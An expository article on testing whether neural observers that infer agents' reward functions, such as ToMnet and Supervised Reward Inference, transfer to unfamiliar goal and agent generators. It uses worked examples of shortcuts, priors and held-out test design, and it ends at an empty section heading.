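# Testing whether learned reward inference transfers across goal and agent generators

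## What reward inference is and why one generator is not enough to test it

Reward inference is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, a robot or a character in a simulated maze. The answer is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent could be in, with higher numbers for the situations it prefers. Machine learning researchers have studied the problem since around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning. More recently, they have trained neural networks to infer rewards directly, using the behaviour of many simulated agents whose goals the researchers already know. A program called a generator produces those agents and goals. If a network scores well on new examples from the same generator, researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether it has learned to infer goals in general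 or only the regularities of that generator.

### From behaviour to rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (such as where the agent is and what is around it), a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function r. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the agent's total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state.

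Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from an agent called the demonstrator, and searches for a reward function that explains them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They found that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. To choose among the candidates, they preferred reward functions under which the observed policy earns much more than other policies.

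Inferring a demonstrator's reward has an advantage over copying its policy: a reward function can, in principle, guide behaviour in a new environment, while a copied policy is tied to the environment in which the demonstrator acted. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) aims for this kind of transfer, and describes how demonstrations in one fixed environment leave part of the reward undetermined. For example, a demonstrator that walks to the right-hand end of a corridor, where a coin lies, may want the coin or may want to be at the end of the corridor. Watching it walk down the same corridor again cannot distinguish the two, but moving the coin can. In the paper's formal setting, as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, provided the demonstrator acts optimally apart from a known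 amount of randomness.

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a behaviour model. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a mapping from reward functions to policies; other authors call it a planner. One common choice is a Boltzmann-rational model, in which the demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q is the total reward it can expect after a, and β sets how reliably it picks the better option. Inverse planning then uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the actions. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a left and a right object, its favourite is worth one unit more, and β is 2. The model predicts that it will go to its favourite 88% of the time. Starting from even odds, one trip to the left puts the probability that it prefers the left object at 88%, and two trips put it at 98%.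 If it actually went left because the left object was closer, the calculation gives the same confident answer, which is wrong. Behaviour alone cannot in general determine both the reward and the behaviour model, so some information has to come from elsewhere.

Meta-learning gets that information from other tasks. An ordinary learner generalises to new data points within one task, while a meta-learner trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to reward functions and state the standard assumption that the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, apply it to a network they call an observer, which receives a few past episodes from a demonstrator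 and must predict what that demonstrator will do in a new world. Training encodes a prior in the network's weights, meaning what to expect of a demonstrator before seeing any of its behaviour. The past episodes then refine that expectation for the individual.

An observer does not have to output a reward function. Rabinowitz and colleagues built one that predicts the demonstrator's next action and which object the demonstrator will end up taking, while Schwarzer and colleagues train theirs to output reward values for any state they query.

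### How a generator makes training data

Rabinowitz and colleagues generate goal-directed demonstrators with a program that first samples a world, which is an 11 by 11 grid with random walls, four objects in random places and a random starting point. The program then samples each demonstrator's rewards from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives four non-negative numbers, one per object, that sum to one. With the concentration parameter set to 0.01, nearly all the weight lands on a single object. The demonstrator receives a penalty of 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall, and taking any object ends the episode.

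The program then uses value iteration to turn the reward into behaviour. It gives every square a provisional value, then repeatedly replaces that value with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next square, until the values stop changing. The demonstrator moves towards the highest value, so its policy is optimal for its own reward function. The program records the demonstrator's walk in this world and in further random worlds. It gives the observer some of these recordings as evidence and uses one as the test case.

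The program samples each demonstrator's reward function, so the correct answer is known exactly, whereas nobody can look up a person's reward function. However, every design choice in the generator becomes a regularity in the data. Each demonstrator in this generator has a reward function that heavily favors one goal, plans without mistakes, and knows the whole map. An observer can learn to rely on any of these regularities without anyone having intended it.

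### Why the question matters for alignment

Such dependence would matter little if the only aim were to predict maze agents, but some proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people want, rely on reward inference. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, a post also titled "LOVE in a simbox", Jacob Cannell (2022) proposes AI systems that come to act for other agents' values or for their empowerment, meaning their ability to get whatever they turn out to want. Such a system would first learn under self-interested drives and build models of the agents around it, and those models would later be connected to its own motives. Developers would test candidate designs in simulated societies. Cannell treats theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, as inverse reinforcement learning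 or something that includes it. The post argues that value learning is "not the challenge", because a system that grows up among other agents must learn their goals to predict them. In Cannell's view, the hard part is connecting those models to the system's own motives and timing the change from selfish to altruistic.

The systems in this proposal would recognise and serve agency in general, which is attractive because it could make them robust. A fixed list of human preferences becomes outdated when circumstances change, whereas a system that can infer what an unfamiliar agent wants could do so again for people in a changed world. This robustness depends entirely on how general the inference is. The inhabitants of a simulated society also come from a generator, and if the system's inference has fitted itself to them, its first real test will be the first people it serves. Cannell may be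 right that value learning emerges on its own in a rich enough social environment, but that is an empirical claim, and the relevant experiments are those that change the agents or the goals between training and test.

### A shortcut, worked through

Suppose a generator puts two objects in each room and creates demonstrators who prefer one of them. An observer sees a few demonstrations from other rooms, then must name the preferred object in a new one. In 90% of the training rooms, the preferred object is also the nearer one. This can easily happen by accident. For example, if the designers discard episodes in which the demonstrator ran out of time, they mostly remove rooms where the preferred object is far away. An observer can now ignore the demonstrations and always answer "nearer". This rule is a shortcut, meaning it uses a regularity left by the generator to predict the right answer in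 training without any inference about the demonstrator. It is right in 90% of the training rooms, while an observer that does infer preferences might be right 85% of the time, whatever the distances.

| Test rooms | Preferred object is the nearer one | Score of "always nearer" | Score of the observer that infers preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Distance balanced | 50% | 50% | 85% |
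| Distance reversed | 10% | 10% | 85% |

The shortcut scores five points higher on new rooms from the training generator, so a developer who chose between the two by that score would choose the wrong one.

A network that could both identify the nearer object and infer preferences would not necessarily use both abilities. If the inference makes its mistakes independently of distance, the nearer object and the inferred favourite will differ in 220 of 1,000 training rooms. The nearer object is the right answer in 135 of those rooms, and the inferred favourite is right in the other 85. So if training counts only right answers, the best policy is to predict the nearer object every time, and inferring preferences does not improve the score. If the training loss scores probabilities instead, the inference is still somewhat useful, because the loss rewards lower confidence in the 220 rooms where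 the two differ.

Two simple checks would expose this particular shortcut. The first is to report results separately for the 100 in every 1,000 rooms from the original generator where the favourite is the further object. "Always nearer" scores zero on these rooms, but an evaluator would have to think of distance beforehand to separate them. The second is to withhold the demonstrations, which leaves the shortcut's score at 90%.

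A good score without demonstrations can also come from a sensible prior. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that their observer beat chance at predicting the next action with no past episodes, because all demonstrators of that kind move away from corners and take an object if it is the only one within reach. Even nearness can be a sensible prior. In one variant, they raised the penalty for each move from 0.01 to 0.5 for 20% of the demonstrators. If its favourite object is worth about one unit and the rest about nothing, such a demonstrator (leaving discounting aside) will go for its favourite only if it is less than two steps further away than the alternative. Predicting that it will go to the nearer object is then mostly correct, though this reveals little about what it likes. A regularity like this is a prior rather than a shortcut if it still holds for the demonstrators the observer is later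 tested on.

When the regularity has no exceptions in training, there are no leftover rooms to report. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a platform game whose program varied the levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin at test time, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. These agents were pursuing a goal rather than inferring one, but the data had the same fault, and varying the levels did not fix it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. The coin was in plain view, which is probably why 2% was enough there when 10% is not enough in the example above. "Go to the coin" is right every time, so it beats any rule with exceptions, whereas a preference inferred from a few walks is noisier and can do worse than such a rule.

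The same pattern appears in language models trained on stories about who knows and believes what. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) audited eight datasets of such stories, partly by asking a language model to propose simple rules and scoring each rule on held-out questions. Four of the eight had shortcuts. On one of them, Hi-ToM, the rule "answer with the place the object was in when the outermost character left" got 95% of the answers right, and 99% on the most deeply nested questions, with no reasoning about anyone's beliefs. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on correct answers from ExploreToM, another of the four. Its score on ExploreToM rose from 62.0% before training to 95.8% after, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 34.2%. A 3-billion-parameter model also rose on ExploreToM, from 49.5% to 96.4%, and fell on Hi-ToM, from 38.5% to 32.5%.

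### Four ways to separate training from test

The least demanding test uses new mazes and reward lists drawn from the same generator. It detects an observer that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on the nearer-object rule, because that rule holds as often in the new mazes as in the old ones.

Changing the parameter ranges makes the test harder. In the pipeline above, a tester might enlarge the grid from 11 squares a side to 15, or raise the concentration parameter from 0.01 to 3 so that demonstrators like several objects at once. An observer that has learned to expect one overwhelming favourite should then do worse. But the program, its planner and the sort of goal stay the same. A generator family is everything that one generator can produce as its parameters vary, so this test stays within one family.

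A held-out family of goals or demonstrators lies outside the training generator. For example, the goals might be to visit objects in a certain order, or the demonstrators might plan by a different method. The developers must not use any example from that family to train the model or to choose it. The second condition is easy to break. If a team trains twenty networks and keeps the one that scores best on the "held-out" family, it has used that family to choose the model, and the score will overstate how well that network transfers.

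No programmer specified human behaviour, and Schwarzer and colleagues give two reasons why single models of it fall short. People show many kinds of error at once, including some that no existing model covers, and they often act to communicate a goal instead of pursuing it, as when someone points. Reward inference is also harder to score on people, because researchers have no record of a person's reward function. They have to assign people a task and treat it as their goal, or test predictions of what people do next.

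This order is only a tendency. The goal of a person walking straight to a visible door may be easier to infer than that of a simulated demonstrator from an unfamiliar family. A low score on a held-out family does not by itself show that transfer failed, because the family may be hard for any observer. The transfer gap corrects for this by measuring how much lower an observer scores on a family when it trains on other families instead of on that one. If an observer scores 90% after training on the family itself and 70% after training on others, the gap is 20 points. If the first score is only 72%, the gap is 2 points, and the low score is mostly due to the family's difficulty.

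A model that Zhong and colleagues trained directly on Hi-ToM scored 89.5% on the simpler questions and over 95% on the harder ones, against about 34% after training on ExploreToM. Only part of this gap of more than 50 points reflects a failure to transfer, because much of the higher score comes from Hi-ToM's own shortcut, which the model trained on ExploreToM had no chance to learn.

### New goals and new agents

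All of these tests can apply to the goals, the agents or both, and the results mean different things in each case. A goal generator produces reward functions and the situations in which they apply. An agent generator turns a reward function into behaviour, including mistakes. The literature does not always distinguish the two. Rabinowitz and colleagues treat the reward function as part of the agent rather than the world, which suits their purposes. A "new agent" in their maze pipeline is therefore the same planner with a new reward function, specified by four numbers, which counts as a new goal in the terms used here.

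Suppose an observer has trained on demonstrators that plan perfectly and each want a single object. Holding out goals means keeping the perfect planner but giving it a different kind of goal, such as staying out of sight of a particular square. If the observer fails, it could not recognise the new goal even though the demonstrator planned in a familiar way. Holding out agents means keeping the old goals but changing the planner, for instance to one that looks only three steps ahead. That demonstrator will often settle for a nearby object because its favourite is more than three steps away, and an observer used to perfect planners will wrongly infer that it prefers the nearby object.

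If a test changes goals and agents together, either of these two errors could explain a failure. Testing on human behaviour usually changes both, and often the surroundings as well. A poor score on human behaviour is therefore hard to interpret unless the same observer has also been tested on familiar agents with new goals and on new agents with familiar goals.

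## Machine Theory of Mind: predicting agents from a species absent from training

Rabinowitz and colleagues ran one of the earliest clear tests of a meta-learned observer on unfamiliar agents. The agents in that test have no goals and move at random, each with its own fixed action probabilities. The training and test populations differ in how strongly those probabilities favor particular actions. Predicting these agents' actions is much simpler than inferring a reward function, but a short formula gives the best possible prediction and shows exactly why an observer that does well on one population does badly on another. The paper's later experiments come closer to reward inference because they use agents that plan or learn, but every kind of agent in those tests also appears in training.

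### ToMnet's three networks

The observer, ToMnet ("theory of mind network"), consists of three neural networks trained together. The character network reads the demonstrator's past episodes, turns each into a short list of numbers, and combines these into a single list that summarises the individual. If there are no past episodes, the summary is all zeros and the prediction depends on the prior alone. The mental-state network takes this summary and what the demonstrator has done so far in the current episode, and produces a summary of the demonstrator's present state. The prediction network takes both summaries and the current maze. It outputs the probability of each next action, the probability that the demonstrator will take each object, and a map of the squares it will visit, with later visits counting for less.

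The observer sees the whole maze and every move, but never the demonstrator's reward function, policy or identity. For each action prediction, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer assigned to the demonstrator's actual action. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not build in a behaviour model, so ToMnet must learn an equivalent from the training population.

### What one observed move is worth

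Agents in the random-agent study can take five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. Each agent has a fixed probability for each action, which it follows in every maze regardless of the walls and objects. The program draws these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration parameter α, and all the agents it can draw with the same α make up a species. At α = 0.01, nearly all of an agent's probability falls on one action, so one agent might almost always go left and another almost always go up. At α = 3, the probabilities are much more even.

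For each species, Rabinowitz and colleagues drew 1,000 agents and trained a separate ToMnet on them. The observer received between zero and ten past episodes, each cut down to a single move, and had to predict the agent's first move in a new maze. They left out the mental-state network because there was no current behaviour for it to process. They then tested each observer on agents from other species, and the observers did badly. This is a mild test of transfer, because it changes α, a parameter of one agent generator, rather than holding out a family of agents.

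If an agent with five possible actions has made n moves and c of them were a particular action, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (c + α) / (n + 5α) that its next move will be the same action. The observer starts with α imaginary sightings of each action. Suppose the observer has seen one move, "left". With α = 0.01, the probability of another "left" is 1.01/1.05, or 0.96, and each of the other four actions gets about 0.0095. With α = 3, the probability of "left" is 4/16, or 0.25, and the others get 0.1875 each. The trained networks learned to approximate these values.

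To score the predictions, Rabinowitz and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's true policy p and the predicted policy q:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

The sum runs over the five actions. The divergence is the average extra loss from predicting with q when the true policy is p, and it is zero if the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

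If the agent chooses all five actions equally often and happened to go left, the divergence for the observer trained on α = 0.01 is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.962) + 0.8 × ln(0.2/0.0095), or about 2.12 nats. For the observer trained on α = 3, it is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.8 × ln(0.2/0.1875), or about 0.007. If the agent always goes left, only one term remains, and the divergence is ln(1/0.962), or 0.04, for the first observer and ln(1/0.25), or 1.39, for the second.

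These two agents are extremes, but averaging the same calculation over whole species gives similar results. On the α = 0.01 species, the average divergence is 0.15 nats for the observer trained on that species and 1.33 for the other observer. On the α = 3 species, the corresponding averages are 0.12 and 2.02. The transfer gaps are therefore about 1.2 and 1.9 nats.

Each observer has learned the correct probabilities for its own species, and no other rule would have a lower average loss there. Among agents with α = 0.01, one that has gone left once will go left the next time in 96% of cases, compared with 25% among agents with α = 3. The prior that makes an observer optimal on its own species also causes its errors on the other. Training on more agents from the same species would not reduce these errors, because it would only make the observer's estimate of that prior more precise.

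The measured size of the failure depends on the metric. Both observers give "left" the highest probability as the next move, so counting correct top guesses would show no difference between them on any agent. KL divergence shows the difference, but it is very sensitive to probabilities near zero. Nearly all of the 2.12 nats comes from the four actions to which the observer gave less than 1% each. Rabinowitz and colleagues switched to a more stable measure in their later experiments for this reason. *Machine Theory of Mind for Autonomous Cyber-Defence* (Swaby, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which adapted ToMnet to predict attackers' routes through computer networks, also ruled out KL divergence, because an attacker's narrow route leaves most of the network with a probability near zero.

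The cross-species comparison used one past move, when the prior has most influence. With more moves, the observed counts outweigh the prior, though this can be slow. After ten moves, all "left", the observer trained on α = 3 still gives another "left" a probability of only 13/25, or 0.52.

### Training on a mixture of species

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained one ToMnet on both species together. It learned that there were two species and adjusted its predictions to the one it seemed to be observing, which is called hierarchical inference. Suppose half of the training agents come from each species. A first move of "left" has a probability of one in five in both, so it doesn't help identify the species. An ideal observer would therefore average the two species' predictions and give "left" a probability of 0.61.

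| Training population | Probability of a second "left" | Divergence if the agent always goes left | Divergence if the agent acts uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 only | 0.96 | 0.04 | 2.12 |
| α = 3 only | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.007 |
| Equal mixture | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

After one move, the mixture avoids the large errors but does worse than the right specialist in both cases. If the second move is also "left", the probability that the agent belongs to the α = 0.01 species rises from 50% to 79%, and if it is anything else, that probability falls to 5%. After five "left" moves, the observer assigns a probability of 0.99 to a sixth "left".

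The same remedy worked with goal-seeking agents. When 20% of them had a high penalty for moving, ToMnet could often infer from one walk whether an agent had that penalty. If the agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek that object again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby one again.

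Mixture training widens the prior to cover the species in the mixture, but the observer can still mispredict an agent from outside it. For example, an agent might go left half the time and right the other half. After seeing three lefts and two rights, the ideal mixture observer concludes that this is probably an α = 3 agent and assigns a total probability of 35% to the three actions the agent never takes. An observer trained on agents with exactly two equally likely actions would make no error after the same five observations.

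More evidence would eventually correct that mistake, because the agent does follow a fixed list of probabilities, but it would not help with an agent that always steps towards the nearest object. Such an agent's ten past moves across random mazes might be three lefts, three rights, two ups and two downs. The mixture observer would treat it as an α = 3 agent and give every action a probability between 12% and 24%, although the maze almost completely determines the next move. ToMnet receives the maze as an input, but the layout never affected the agents' actions in training. Training therefore did not reward using that input, and ToMnet would mistake an agent with a clear goal for a random one.

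### New seeds of familiar species

A new goal-seeking agent is only the familiar planner with a new reward list. The experiment with agents trained by deep reinforcement learning can look more demanding, because these agents are themselves neural networks and earn the most by reaching a subgoal first and then a preferred object. There are three species. One is blind and remembers only its own actions and rewards, another sees a 5 by 5 window around itself but has no memory, and the third has both the window and a memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 such agents and tested on 120 others, which Rabinowitz and colleagues describe as novel agents it had never seen.

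The description is accurate, but the test networks were only partly new. A random seed fixes a network's starting weights and the chance events of its training. For each species, Rabinowitz and colleagues took ten test networks with new seeds, 30 in all. They then made four versions of each by relabelling the objects in its input, so that a network that had learned to seek the blue object would seek the pink one instead. All three species and all four preferences were present in training. The training and test networks were also selected the same way, from the 20 best performers out of 33 seeds in each condition.

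The test agents were new individuals from families seen in training, and ToMnet predicted them about as well as the training agents. With all three networks in place, its average loss on the next action was 0.72 nats for new behaviour from the training agents and 0.73 for the test agents. A loss of 0.73 corresponds to a typical probability of 48% for the action taken. The loss for predicting which objects an agent would take was slightly lower on the test agents (0.14) than on the training agents (0.16). ToMnet had therefore not just memorised individuals, but these scores are little evidence of how well it would predict unfamiliar species.

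ToMnet relied heavily on the demonstrations, so the experiment rules out the shortcut of ignoring them. When Rabinowitz and colleagues shuffled the character summaries, so that ToMnet predicted each agent's behaviour from another agent's past, the action loss on test agents rose from 0.73 to 1.69. This is slightly worse than the 1.61 from giving all five actions equal probability. New seeds also bring some variety. Among the test agents that could see but not remember, ToMnet separated two groups its designers had not known about, one that explored by keeping to the wall on one side and one that kept to the wall on the other.

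To test ToMnet on a held-out species, Rabinowitz and colleagues could, for example, have trained it on the blind and the memoryless agents and tested it on those with both sight and memory. They had trained 660 networks with five fields of view and two architectures, but they used this variety to broaden the training population without holding out any species.

### What later work has made of the approach

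Later accounts sometimes fail to distinguish a new individual from a new species. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) says that ToMnet generalises well to a species it has never seen, but the original results do not support this. In the only experiment that changed the species, ToMnet predicted best on the species it had trained on.

Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin reach the opposite conclusion in a paper included in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They built an open-source model similar to ToMnet, with more varied mazes, and found that it accurately predicted agents' movements, even when the agents had false beliefs. They attribute this mainly to pattern recognition, because about 10% of the training data consisted of false-belief scenarios. Their explanation is plausible but not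 established, since they do not report testing the model on an unfamiliar species or training a version without those scenarios.

Rabinowitz and colleagues had run a version of the missing control. In some of their mazes, the objects had a 10% chance of swapping places when the agent reached its subgoal. If this happened out of sight, the agent carried on towards the place where its preferred object had been, and ToMnet predicted that it would. They then trained another ToMnet on the same agents in mazes without swaps, and its predictions followed the same pattern. The network had therefore transferred to a new kind of event, although the agents were familiar. This does not settle whether the network represents beliefs, because an observer that had only learned that distant squares have little effect on an agent's next move might make similar predictions.

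*Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tests how well an observer predicts agents when it meets the training species one after another instead of all at once. It trains ToMnet on 32 types of agent that search for a key and a door of their favourite colour. The types differ in colour preference, field of view and search strategy. Some wander at random, while others guess where an object is and go to check. When the types were mixed together in training, ToMnet identified the current intention of the guess-and-check agents (finding, approaching or picking something up) 76% of the time. When the types were introduced one after another, its accuracy fell to 53% or 47%, depending on the order. The paper's own design, in which an agent's past behaviour sets some of the weights of the prediction network, scored 82% with mixed training and 56%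 or 55% with sequential training. All these agents had appeared in training, so the drop reflects forgetting as well as any failure to transfer. The paper also reports average accuracy on types that had not yet been introduced, which is closer to a held-out test, and its design outperformed ToMnet on this measure as well.

Cuzzolin (2026) argues in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that one-off training is bound to fail and that observers should keep updating from experience, as people do. These results complicate that proposal. Such an observer could adapt to a species its designers had not foreseen, but if it gets worse at predicting earlier species as it learns new ones, its prior will still be narrow.

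A few later studies do change the agent. In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (2022), an observer learned from the behaviour of agents with its own decision system and then watched less capable ones. The less capable agents' planner considered fewer possible futures, and they took up to four times as long to find a target. Learning to attribute beliefs improved the observer's predictions about as much for these agents as for familiar ones. Both groups used the same planning algorithm, so this too was a change of parameter. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) replaces ToMnet's numerical summary with a short program that a language model writes to explain the observed behaviour. These programs predicted both scripted and human agents better than competing methods and transferred better to new environments.

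The need for transfer is most obvious in cooperation, where an assistant regularly meets partners it did not train with. *MetaMind* (2026) argues that most earlier methods need further training to handle new partners or group sizes because they depend on prior information about the group. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains a language model to represent its partner's thinking as vectors instead of words. It reports better results than all its baselines in five cooperative and competitive settings, and success with partners absent from training. During training, however, it needs access to the partner's written reasoning, and both sides must use the same base model. As with the programs in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, much of the prior probably comes from the language model's earlier training on human text. If so, success with a new partner is harder to interpret than in the random-agent study, where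 α specified everything the observer could have learned about the agents' species.

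## Supervised Reward Inference: a guarantee that holds for one source of behaviour

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the rewards inferred by their method, Supervised Reward Inference, become as good as the demonstrations allow. The proof covers almost all demonstrators, including those who never attempt the task, as long as their habits stay the same between training and use.

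### From demonstrations to rewards

The training data cover many tasks, each with a set of demonstrations and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. The demonstrations contain observations but no actions, and the labelled states don't have to appear in them. The demonstrations only need to identify the task, while the labelled states need to cover everywhere a robot might go when it later learns from the inferred reward.

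A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, turns each demonstration into a list of numbers. A second network pools these lists into a single list called the task embedding. Another branch encodes a state, and a final network combines this encoding with the task embedding to predict the state's reward. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards. Given demonstrations of a new task, the observer computes the embedding once and can then predict the reward of any state. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses these predictions to train a policy.

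Like ToMnet, the observer has no built-in behaviour model and has to learn one from its training data.

### Why the best prediction is a posterior mean

Let T be the demonstrations, R the unknown reward function and f(s, T) the observer's prediction for state s. Training minimises the average of (f(s, T) − R(s))². Now fix one state s and one set of demonstrations t. Different reward functions can lead to the same demonstrations, so R(s) can still vary. If m(s, t) is its average over the training tasks that produce t, the expected loss splits into two parts:

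E[(f(s, t) − R(s))² | T = t] = (f(s, t) − m(s, t))² + Var(R(s) | T = t)

The cross term disappears because R(s) − m(s, t) averages to zero. The observer has no influence on the variance, so the best it can do is to predict m(s, t), the posterior mean. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each reward function in that mean:

P(R | t) ∝ P(R) × P(t | R)

P(R) is how often the goal generator produces R, and P(t | R) is how often the agent generator produces t when given R. An observer that minimises its loss therefore learns the combined effect of the two generators.

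Averaging reward functions is the right choice for planning. The expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … is m(s₀) + γm(s₁) + …, where m is the mean reward, so the policy with the highest expected return under m also has the highest expected return on average across the posterior.

### Where the proof stops

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the observer's predictions converge to m as the number of training tasks grows. Most of their assumptions are technical: the state and action spaces are compact (roughly, closed and bounded), total rewards are bounded, and the network varies smoothly with its inputs and is flexible enough to represent m. They also assume that the labelled states cover the whole state space and that training finds the lowest possible loss. If the predicted rewards are within δ of m everywhere, the resulting policy falls short of the best achievable expected return by at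 most 2δ/(1 − γ). This bound is 20δ when γ = 0.9, the value in their experiments.

The convergence holds for every state and for every set of demonstrations in the support of the training distribution, roughly the sets that training could produce. The proof applies this result to a new task by assuming that the new demonstrations also come from the training distribution. If they don't, the guarantee can fail in two ways.

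If a new demonstrator behaves in a way that never occurs in training, the theorem places no limit on the observer's answer. Two observers that both satisfy the theorem could then disagree completely.

Familiar behaviour may also have a different cause. Suppose each training demonstrator wants one of two objects, the left or the right with equal probability, and walks to that object 90% of the time. The wanted object has a reward of 1 and the other has 0. After seeing a walk to the left, the ideal observer predicts a reward of 0.9 for the left object, with an average squared error of 0.09. Now suppose new demonstrators walk to the wrong object 90% of the time. The observer still predicts 0.9 after the same walk, but the correct mean is 0.1, so its average squared error rises to 0.73. An observer that ignored the demonstrations and always predicted 0.5 would have an error of only 0.25. More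 training data would bring a learned model's prediction closer to 0.9, as the theorem guarantees, but that prediction would still be wrong for the new demonstrators.

### A robot arm with four kinds of demonstrator

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the reaching task, the arm has to move its gripper to a goal position, and in the harder pick-and-place task, it has to carry an object there. By default, the observer trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states, and they ran every experiment 30 times. The demonstrators fall into four main types:

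- Noisy demonstrators move towards the goal, but at each step they may head for a random location instead.
- Offset demonstrators move directly to the wrong place. A parameter α sets the offset: at 1 they go to the goal itself, and at −1 they go to its mirror image across a fixed point on the table. They always do the same thing, so the observer received only one demonstration per task.
- Circling demonstrators trace a circle around the mirror image of the goal. The arm can't always reach the far side of the circle, so averaging its positions doesn't give the centre. The observer received ten of these demonstrations per task.
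- Gesturing demonstrators reach towards the place where the object should go but never pick it up.

The score is one minus the fraction of the starting distance to the goal that remains, averaged over the episode. On pick-and-place, policies trained on rewards inferred from gestures scored 0.822, against 0.903 for policies trained on the true rewards. Three imitation methods, which assume that the demonstrator is doing the task, scored zero or slightly below. With circling demonstrators, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.78 on pick-and-place, against 0.96 and 0.90 with the true rewards.

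These results depended on having many tasks. With 80 tasks instead of 1,280, the pick-and-place score for circling demonstrators fell from 0.78 to 0.50, and it fell to 0.02 when each task also had only 100 labelled states. Many failures came from gaps in the labelled states, where the policy found places with wrongly high predicted reward. A variant that predicts the goal's coordinates instead of a reward function scored 0.76 on pick-and-place with the same 80 tasks, probably because a small error in the coordinates does less harm than a small error in a reward function that a policy can exploit.

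The experiments support the claim that the observer can learn very different behaviour models from data. However, no observer is trained on one type of demonstrator and tested on another, even in the appendices or the reruns of an earlier gridworld benchmark, so the experiments can't show how much the score would drop.

The offset demonstrators would make such a test easy. The mirror point has horizontal coordinates (0, 0.55). Suppose an observer has trained only on demonstrators that go to the mirror image of their goal, and then sees one go directly to its goal at (0.2, 0.6). It would place the goal at (−0.2, 0.5). It has often seen this movement in training, so the mistake could not be detected from the input.

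Training on a mixture of direct and mirrored demonstrators would remove this false certainty but wouldn't identify the goal. Each movement would fit two goals equally well, and the posterior mean would average their reward functions. Repeated demonstrations would be identical, so they wouldn't help. The mixture would be more useful with noisy demonstrators, because the scatter in their movements shows how noisy they are.

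### The same assumption in earlier work

Meta-inverse reinforcement learning relied on the same assumption several years earlier. Its observers train on demonstrations without reward labels, so the designers must supply a behaviour model. Two papers from 2019 use the maximum-entropy model, which is close to the Boltzmann-rational model but applies to whole trajectories. In a deterministic environment, it makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

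Xu and colleagues learn starting weights for a reward network. For each training task, their algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to fit a few demonstrations, then measures how well the adjusted network fits other demonstrations of the same task. It changes the starting weights to improve the fit to those other demonstrations. The starting weights act as a prior because a few small adjustments can't move the network far from them.

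Supervised Reward Inference tested its method on new tasks in simulated houses that were absent from training. With five demonstrations, the inferred rewards led to success on 56.3% of pick-and-place tasks, compared with 48.1% for a reward network trained from scratch. On simple navigation, the figures were 91.0% and 89.9%. In a second environment, the images that represent goals and obstacles were held out, and the method again did better than the alternatives. These tests hold out scenes and objects, but the demonstrators follow the same behaviour model throughout.

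Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, infer a short numerical code for the task from a single demonstration and feed it to a reward network. In their problem statement, the new demonstration comes from the same task distribution and the same expert policy as the training data. Their hardest tests changed the environment after the demonstration. When they moved a barrier in a maze from one side to the other, a policy trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4, while policies learned directly from demonstrations scored about −29. When they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the policy trained on the inferred reward scored 153, compared with 331 for the expert and between −51 and −28 for the policies learned directly from demonstrations. These results are good evidence that a reward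 function can transfer to new surroundings better than a policy, but they don't test whether the observer can interpret a new kind of demonstrator.

### What a finite list of tasks teaches

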